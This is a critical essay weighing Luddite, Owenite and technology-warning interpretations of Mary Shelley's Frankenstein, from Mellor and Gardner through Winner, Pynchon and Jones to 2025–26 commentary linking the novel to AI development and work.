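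Mellor read Victor as an industrialist who collects limbs as a factory owner collects "hands", and called his project "identical with that of bourgeois capitalism". She took the creature's line "You are my creator, but I am your master" as a forecast of workers overthrowing their employers. Within a page, she turned to gene-splicing and nuclear weapons, and treated the creature as a technology out of control. She blamed both dangers on science without moral responsibility, but they call for different remedies. Victor should have treated the creature better if he represents a worker, but should not have built him at all if he represents a bomb.

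Elsie Michie, who also drew on Marx, saw Victor as the alienated worker, cut off from the thing he makes. Since two critics using the same theory can read Victor as either employer or worker, the plot doesn't force either reading. In "Promethean Politics", another chapter of her 1988 book, Mellor compared Victor to a political leader who puts his own interests before those of his fellow citizens. Gardner's version is closer to this comparison.

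### Gardner's Luddites

Gardner read Victor as the British government and upper classes, and the creature as the Luddites. She admitted at the start that there was "no hard and fast evidence" that Mary Shelley intended this, and relied on similarities she found "striking enough". She quoted only one remark from Mary's letters, about Cobbett, which Mary wrote after finishing the book.

Her parallels follow the order of the plot. The workers and the creature both begin by asking. Workers repeatedly petitioned Parliament from 1810 without success, and on the glacier the creature repeatedly begs Victor to listen. Then they threaten. A letter of April 1812 signed "General Justice" gave the owner of some cloth-dressing machines a week to remove them, or the senders would burn his factory. The creature promises to "glut the maw of death" if Victor refuses him. Next they attack property, as the creature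 does when he burns the De Laceys' cottage, and they kill only after someone has shot at them. William Cartwright's defenders shot two men at Rawfolds before Luddites murdered a mill owner. In the novel, the drowning girl's companion shoots the creature some months before the creature kills his first victim, William Frankenstein.

The history of the shooting supports Gardner's argument more than she realised. She says Cartwright shed blood first, in April 1812, but a Luddite had already been shot dead at Bulwell the previous November. Luddites therefore held back from killing for about five months after that death, though the men at Bulwell and the men who shot Horsfall belonged to different trades in different counties.

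Many revolts follow this sequence. The French drew up lists of grievances in 1789 before they stormed the Bastille. A parallel would favour the Luddites in particular only if it involved something they did that other rebels did not. The novel has stronger specific links to the French Revolution. Mary Shelley set the story in the 1790s and put Victor in Barruel's Ingolstadt, and the creature learns his politics from Volney, a writer of the revolutionary years.

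Gardner's parallel between the Luddites' targets and the creature's looks more specific. The *Leeds Mercury* reported in December 1811 that the Luddites broke only the frames of masters who had cut wages, and the creature kills only people close to Victor. But the Luddites attacked the frames that were harming them, while the creature spares Victor, who harmed him, and kills people who never did, beginning with a child. Gardner says he kills William "by mistake" while trying to silence him. In the novel, though, the creature has just learned that William is a Frankenstein and told the boy he will be his first victim. He then plants evidence on Justine, who is hanged for the murder. She is a servant, so she represents the working class more literally than the creature does.

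In her last parallel, Gardner argues that the novel recommends kindness as the remedy, because society could keep its classes and avoid revolution if everyone accepted their responsibilities to others. The creature does ask for this, promising to repay "the interchange of kindness" with tears of gratitude. But the Luddite knitters wanted agreed prices and an end to cut-ups, and a kind hosier could still have paid them too little. A Luddite letter that Gardner quotes declares "We petition no more" and demands an Act of Parliament against harmful machinery.

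The best evidence in the article is an 1813 pamphlet, George Beaumont's *The Beggar's Complaint*. Beaumont called the sufferings of the poor the "legitimate offspring" of a "proud monster Aristocracy", and he attacked a government that drove men mad by oppression and then hanged them for being mad. He thought oppression corrupted both sides, which Gardner compares to the way Victor and the creature destroy each other. He ended by quoting the French writer Saint-Pierre: "Man is born good. It is Society that renders him wicked!" At least one defender of the Luddites therefore explained them almost exactly as Percy Shelley explained the creature. But Beaumont's monster is the ruling class, and Gardner gives no sign that Mary read Beaumont. The idea that society corrupts people was common among radicals, and Mary got it from her father.

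The story also lacks much of what distinguished the Luddites. They worked in bands, and their neighbours refused to inform on them, whereas the creature has nobody. Ure described trade unionists as "unruly lower members" attacking the "inventive head" of industry. Anderson (2002), in *Misery Made Me a Fiend*, remarks that this could describe the novel, except that the creature has no union to join. His solitude could still support reading him as a worker. Until 1824 the law forbade workers to combine, and Victor destroys the creature's mate because he fears what the two might do together. Victor resembles a frightened government rather well here, but on this reading the authorities have prevented the creature from becoming a Luddite.

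The creature breaks no machines. Only Victor destroys a manufactured thing because of the harm it might do, when he tears up the companion he is making for the creature.

Victor does not have a factory either. He inherits enough to live on, sells nothing and wants no work from the creature. Hosiers wronged the knitters by underpaying them for work the hosiers needed done, while Victor wrongs the creature by abandoning it. Gardner's comparison of Victor to the government is therefore better than Mellor's comparison of him to a factory owner, since Parliament abandoned the croppers when it repealed their protective laws in 1809. Gardner writes that the creature and the textile workers both felt shut out of positions they "ought to hold", and adds that the workers had once held theirs. This is a large difference, because the croppers were defending a place they had held for generations and the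 Luddites appealed to old laws and customs, while the creature has never had a place and has no laws or customs to appeal to.

Gardner could reply that she claimed only that the history can "enrich and illuminate" the novel, whatever its author intended. That defends part of her argument, since someone who knows about the ignored petitions will hear the creature's "listen to me" differently. Nor does she have to prove that the Luddite reading is the only one. Baldick finds in the book "an abundant excess of meanings", and Halberstam, in *Making Monsters*, objects that whenever critics fix the monster as one thing, "some aspect of it escapes unread". But by the end Gardner says that Mary Shelley was "ahead of her time in suggesting" philanthropy as the answer to industrial unrest, which is a claim about what Shelley meant and needs the evidence that Gardner had said she lacked.

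### Robert Owen's new people

Anderson also takes Victor and the creature to represent the governing classes and the labourers, and he too declines to call the book a deliberate allegory. But he compares Victor to Robert Owen, who ran the cotton mills at New Lanark in Scotland. In *A New View of Society*, which he began publishing in 1813, Owen promised that the right education would produce "a race of rational or superior beings". Victor similarly expects that "a new species would bless me as its creator and source".

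Owen believed that circumstances entirely form a person's character, so he thought it useless to call violent workers wicked. He warned that employers who treated people as "mere instruments of gain" were giving them "a ferocity of character" that would endanger the country unless Parliament stepped in. His view is close to the creature's account of himself, and both probably come from Godwin, whom Owen often visited. There is no evidence that Owen and Mary Shelley ever met. Anderson mentions her close friendship with Owen's son, Robert Dale Owen, but he was fourteen when she began the novel, so the friendship can't explain much about it.

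Owen resembles Victor more than any hosier does, because he had Victor's ambition as well as a mill. He also favoured something like Gardner's remedy, benevolence from above, though he wanted laws to support it. Gardner reads the novel as a plea for benevolence, but Anderson reads it as a warning about benevolent people who expect to manufacture good characters and be thanked for it. Victor expects more gratitude than any father ever earned, and then deserts his creature. Owen's followers called him the "Social Father", and Anderson argues that he never managed to treat workers as equals, however much he wanted to help them.

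Anderson also cites a remark that, unlike the Cobbett letter, predates the novel. Travelling home from Germany in 1814, Mary complained in her journal about her "disgusting" lower-class fellow passengers. It would be easier for God "to make entirely new men", she wrote, than to "purify such monsters as these". She was complaining about their manners and had no riot in mind, and the remark shows she was less consistently sympathetic to the poor than Gardner's reading requires. Still, two years before *Frankenstein* she had mentioned common people, monsters and the making of new men in one sentence, which is closer to the book than anything Gardner quotes from her letters.

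## The novel as a warning about technology and AI, 1977–2026

In 1977 the political theorist Langdon Winner ended a long book on technology out of control with a chapter called "Frankenstein's Problem", in which he also recommended a kind of Luddism. He compared the creature to technology, not to workers as Gaskell and the critics who followed her had done. Many people now make Winner's comparison when they bring up the novel in arguments about AI, but he didn't think the creature was the problem.

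### Winner's neglected invention

In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) complained that most people knew the story from bad films. In the usual plot, as he told it, an assistant steals a criminal's brain by mistake, the monster runs wild, and the townspeople destroy him. The trouble comes from a faulty part, and everyone is safe once the monster is dead. In the novel, the creature starts out harmless. He smiles at Victor and reaches out a hand, but Victor runs away, leaves the house the next morning and makes no arrangements for him. Winner thought the whole book was about things "created but not in a context of sufficient care".

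Winner thought that modern societies behave like Victor. People put great intelligence into developing a technology and stop thinking about it once it works. He considered this almost unavoidable, because people invent a device so that they won't have to think about the task again. But the systems they have stopped thinking about determine how they live, often more firmly than laws do. Victor, he wrote, first expected his creation to be perfect and then decided that it was a disaster he could do nothing about.

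Winner's remedy was "epistemological Luddism", which meant taking technologies apart to learn what they do to people. A group might agree to give up cars, television or the telephone for a time, record their discomfort as evidence, and then decide whether to use them again and on what terms. An institution could disconnect part of its system and study the confusion that followed. The easiest experiment was to stop repairing systems that were already failing. He insisted that nobody should smash anything with a sledgehammer. The philosopher Nordmann later traced the idea to the politics and art of twentieth-century modernism.

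Winner described the original Luddites as unemployed workers with a flair for drama, but he credited them with two sensible tests of a new machine: whether it improves the product and whether it improves the work. The first test fits the knitters' complaint about cut-ups very well. Neither test covers pay, which the knitters bargained over throughout the attacks.

Winner's remedy doesn't fit well with his reading of the novel. The creature asks for care and company, and only Victor takes an invention apart, when he destroys the unfinished mate. Winner could answer that he wanted people to disconnect things temporarily and then make a choice, whereas Victor acted in a panic. A harder problem is that the creature can suffer, so Victor owes him something for his own sake, whereas makers who neglect a telephone network wrong only the people who have to live with it. Winner also made the creature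 more innocent than Mary Shelley did. He wrote that the creature killed a young boy unintentionally, much the same excuse that Gardner later made for William's murder.

Winner suspected that Mary was criticising her husband's faith in Prometheus, the rebel who brings people fire and knowledge, and he pointed to Percy's play *Prometheus Unbound*. Percy began the play only after the novel came out, but Mary may still have been answering the ideas behind it, which she had been hearing from him for years.

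### Pynchon's Luddite novel

The novelist Thomas Pynchon (1984) made the best-known case for calling *Frankenstein* a Luddite book in *Is it O.K. to be a Luddite?*, published in the *New York Times Book Review* on 28 October 1984. He was replying to C. P. Snow, who had said in a 1959 lecture that literary intellectuals were "natural Luddites" because they had never tried to understand the Industrial Revolution. Pynchon answered that the real Luddites weren't reacting to a new machine, since the stocking frame dated from 1589. In his account, people resented machines because they concentrated capital in the hands of owners who did no work, and because each machine did the work of a certain number of people. The second reason fits the knitters poorly, because frames had replaced hand knitters long before 1811, and the men who broke frames that year made their living working on them.

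Pynchon thought that people who feel powerless imagine a champion as oversized as whatever threatens them. He called this figure the Badass, who is Big, and Bad in the sense of being able to do mischief on a large scale. His examples included King Ludd and Victor's creature, who is eight feet tall. Pynchon wrote that if the Luddite novel were a genre, *Frankenstein* "would be the first and among the best", because it warned of what can happen when technology and the people who practise it get out of hand.

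This makes the creature both a Badass, like the machine-breaker King Ludd, and an example of technology out of hand, the kind of thing Ludd attacked.

Pynchon pointed out that Victor seems to use surgery, chemistry, electricity and perhaps some alchemy, and that nothing about the creature or the way it was made is mechanical. This was part of his argument that stories like *Frankenstein* and Horace Walpole's *The Castle of Otranto* preserved a belief in miracles at a time when reason and industry were driving it out. In *Otranto*, usually regarded as the first Gothic novel, pieces of a gigantic armoured ghost turn up around a castle until they come together. Pynchon argued that a writer who insists on a miracle denies the machine "at least some of its claims on us". By the same reasoning, he called King Kong a "classic Luddite saint".

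This theory of Gothic fiction is appealing, but it undermines Pynchon's ranking. If a miracle is enough to make a novel Luddite, *Otranto* came first, about fifty years before *Frankenstein* and before there were any Luddites. If the novel must also warn about technology, the ranking depends on whether Victor's work counts as technology, and Pynchon had just described how little machinery it involves.

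Pynchon doubted that computers would attract the hostility that knitting frames once had, because writers were rushing to buy word processors. He thought Luddites might even come to hope for miracles from computers, such as a cure for cancer. He ended by predicting that the next great challenge would come when research in artificial intelligence, molecular biology and robotics converged. He said it would be "amazing and unpredictable", and he hoped it would catch even the most senior leaders unprepared.

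Pynchon called the prospect something for "all good Luddites to look forward to", though his forecast could easily be quoted today as an early warning about AI. A few lines earlier he had complained that admirals, generals and chief executives had become too powerful for ordinary people to resist, and in the forecast they are the ones taken by surprise. He was half joking, and he made no prediction about jobs.

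### Jones's objection

In *Against Technology* (2006), Steven Jones, a scholar of Romantic literature, argued that readers had put most of the technology into *Frankenstein* themselves. He was mainly answering writers of the 1990s and early 2000s, including Kirkpatrick Sale, a prominent critic of computers, and the newspaper columnist William Safire. Both had quoted the creature's line "You are my creator, but I am your master" as a warning about technology taking over.

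Jones read the line in the context of its scene. The creature has just watched Victor tear up his mate and is trying to terrify Victor into starting again, so he wants more of Victor's science. Jones blamed the creature's violence on Victor's disgust and his destruction of the mate, and argued that it had very little to do with the technique of reviving corpses. Jones somewhat overstated the importance of this scene, since William and Justine are already dead by then, but William's murder also follows from the way people have treated the creature.

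Jones also found the book less hostile to science than its reputation suggests. On his deathbed Victor warns the explorer Walton against ambition, even in science, and then takes it back, saying that "another may succeed". Percy had filled his rooms at Oxford with chemical equipment, and as late as 1820 he invested in a friend's steamboat. His circle saw scientific and political experiments as parts of the same project, so someone could support the Luddites in 1812 and still be enthusiastic about inventions. Jones thought Mary's attitude to science was ambivalent, and that Victor fails because he lacks sympathy and responsibility.

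McKusick summarises Jones as arguing that the Luddite interpretation "fundamentally misreads" Mary Shelley's ambivalence. Jones himself was less blunt, writing that he had "no desire to correct" such readings and was more interested in why people make them.

Jones's evidence on the machinery is strong, and some of it comes from outside *Frankenstein*. Mary's later novel *The Last Man* (1826) is set in the twenty-first century, yet almost the only futuristic thing in it is travel by balloon. A comic sketch published in 1829 had steam-powered servants and robotic hunting machines, so Jones concluded that such images were available to Mary and that she chose not to use them. The sketch came out too late to show what was available to her in 1816, but the two novels do suggest that machines didn't much interest her.

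Frankenstein's laboratory equipment came from later adaptations. Nineteenth-century theatres gave him a laboratory with glassware, fire and steam. James Whale's 1931 film added the bolts in the creature's neck and a room full of electrical apparatus. *Frankenstein 1970*, made in 1958, gave the scientist a nuclear power source and a giant computer. People who see the creature as a natural symbol for AI are probably remembering the films.

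Jones then argued that reading the novel as an allegory of Luddism requires Victor to be some sort of industrialist and the creature to represent machinery, while the creature's revenge represents the Luddites' revenge on machinery. It's hard to see how the creature could represent both the machines and the people who broke them. Pynchon's reading has the same difficulty, as does any other that combines the worker and machine interpretations.

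The last part of the objection concerns the word "Luddite". The Luddites acted together against particular machines and employers. Neo-Luddism, the modern outlook that opposes or distrusts technology in general, appeals mostly to intellectuals and office workers and is usually a personal conviction. Jones put Winner's "epistemological Luddism" in this category because it takes place mainly in the mind. He also said that Winner had very little to say about the novel itself, which is unfair, since Winner spent several pages retelling it. When Jones told people about Yorkshire workers smashing cloth-finishing machines, they would eagerly agree with the Luddites' "philosophy", meaning that their own computers made them angry. The physicist Robert Park began his *Physics Today* review of the book, *Against Technology*, by asking who hasn't wanted to attack a laptop with a hammer (Park 2007).

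Much of Pynchon's case still holds. The novel's lack of machinery hardly weakens it, because he had already admitted that the creature wasn't mechanical. Jones also granted that the novel represents the dangers of unregulated science "in a general way", which is close to Pynchon's warning about the people who practise technology. The comparison between the creature and King Ludd still works in that both are frightening giants, though Ludd's followers invented him to fight for them and the creature fights only for himself. But the label "Luddite" doesn't fit the novel, because the Luddites fought over who would control a machine, what it would make and what the work would pay, and none of these is at issue in Victor's work.

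### Victor as an AI developer

Guillermo del Toro's film of *Frankenstein*, which Netflix released in 2025, prompted more comparisons with AI. In a discussion of the film on the Boston radio station WBUR (2025), the host asked what Victor and his creature could teach people about hubris while AI companies were pursuing superintelligence. In a clip played on the programme, del Toro seemed more worried about parents. He said that no generation in history had raised its children properly all over the world, and that an AI might get the information but would miss the "alchemy" of emotion and experience.

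Other commentators also wrote about the creature's upbringing. *Can AI developers avoid Frankenstein's fateful mistake?* (The Star, 2025) argued that popular culture had misread the novel, and that its real lesson was "don't walk away from what you create". In *Time to rein in our Frankenstein monster*, Patricca (2026) wrote "We are Victor now" and likewise blamed Victor for leaving the creature to learn about the world alone. Winner had interpreted the novel this way nearly fifty years earlier. Patricca's headline fits this interpretation poorly, because it calls for restraining the creature rather than raising it.

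*Victor Frankenstein, ABD*, a review of del Toro's film in Public Books, compares Victor to the young founders of technology companies. It describes Mary Shelley's Victor as an undergraduate who will soon drop out, not a doctor, with no mentor to restrain him. That description at least fits the Victor of the novel, who is much less grand than the one in the films.

The Star's columnist also claimed that the important choice comes "after creation, not before". That is true of the first creature, but Victor has a chance to decide in advance about the second. Halfway through making the creature a mate, he realises that she might refuse to keep a promise the creature made before she existed, and he stops. More murders follow, but Mary Shelley never shows whether finishing the work would have been worse. Companies that have released one AI model and are building the next face both choices at once,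 so advice about looking after what they have already made covers only half of their problem.

These writers were concerned with control and responsibility. In *AI's Frankenstein Moment*, published in *TIME*, Luzzi (2026) also argued that the novel can help people understand and deal with AI.

The Spanish economist and former government minister Alberto Garzón thinks that comparing AI to Frankenstein's monster mostly helps AI companies. In *Have we lost control over AI?*, Garzón (2026) called the monster "a convenient story" that distracts people from the doctor, although Winner, at least, used the story to draw attention to the doctor. Garzón noted that AI executives have warned for years that their products might wipe out humanity, while their companies' share prices have soared. He was more worried about the jobs that support millions of families, the power of a few private firms, and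 the electricity and water that data centres use. His suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether the warnings are true, because a company can also profit from a correct warning.

### Back to the workers

In December 2026 Eliana Como brought the Luddites back into the debate with *Technology creates monsters. The impact of artificial intelligence on work*, published in International Viewpoint. She first treated the creature as a machine, placing it between Talos, the bronze giant of Greek myth, and HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. She then treated the creature as a worker. She wrote that he is reasonable until Victor refuses to help him live with dignity, just as the Luddites were reasonable until machines cut their wages. In her view the authorities then portrayed the Luddites as monsters too.

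The change of reading matters when Como turns to AI, because if the creature is a mistreated worker, his counterpart today would be someone like the "data workers" she describes, the millions of people whose labour AI depends on, rather than the AI system. She objects to AI mainly because a few people get the benefits and because it intensifies work, and she says the problem isn't technology in itself. The knitters could have agreed with most of that. Her history is too kind to the Luddites when it says their anger was never directed at individuals, since Luddites shot William Horsfall dead.

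Como says there is no evidence that Mary Shelley meant to express solidarity with the Luddites. She refers readers to *Blood in the Machine*, the journalist Brian Merchant's 2023 history of the movement, for the view that Mary did. Merchant's claim that the Luddites inspired Mary needs better evidence than the Cobbett letter.

Jones quotes a more useful letter, which Claire Clairmont wrote to Byron from Bath late in 1816. She told him that "Your Nottingham weavers" had risen, fortified a village and issued a declaration, which Cobbett had printed cheaply. She added that 20,000 people had met at Spa Fields in London two days before. The big reform meetings there were on 15 November and 2 December, when Mary was also in Bath, drafting the novel. So her stepsister was following the news from Nottingham while Mary wrote, and associated the workers with Byron. The two women probably talked about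 it. But Claire was describing a political rising rather than machine-breaking, and the letter doesn't show what Mary thought. Jones concludes only that the Luddites were plausibly among the violent, oppressed people who inspired the creature.

Garzón and Como both write about work, but they fear different things, and the same difference existed in 1812. Garzón fears that AI will replace people and doubts that the economy will create new jobs for them. That was the croppers' position, and it contradicts Lord Lauderdale's assurance that improved machinery would soon require more labour. Como's complaint about harder work under tighter control is closer to that of the knitters, who still had their machines but were losing control over prices and quality. Employment figures alone can't establish which of them is right, as the case of the spinners who worked with Ure's "Iron Man" shows.

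Software engineers are hard to compare with the Luddites. In October 2026 the programmer Sean Goedecke argued that they resemble the people who built the machines more than the people who broke them. The croppers didn't design the shearing frame and the spinners didn't patent the mule, but a programmer who helps build a system that writes software may be making the tool that lowers their own pay. That doesn't settle whether they should break it, and many programmers who have never worked on AI will face the same tool without having had a say in it.
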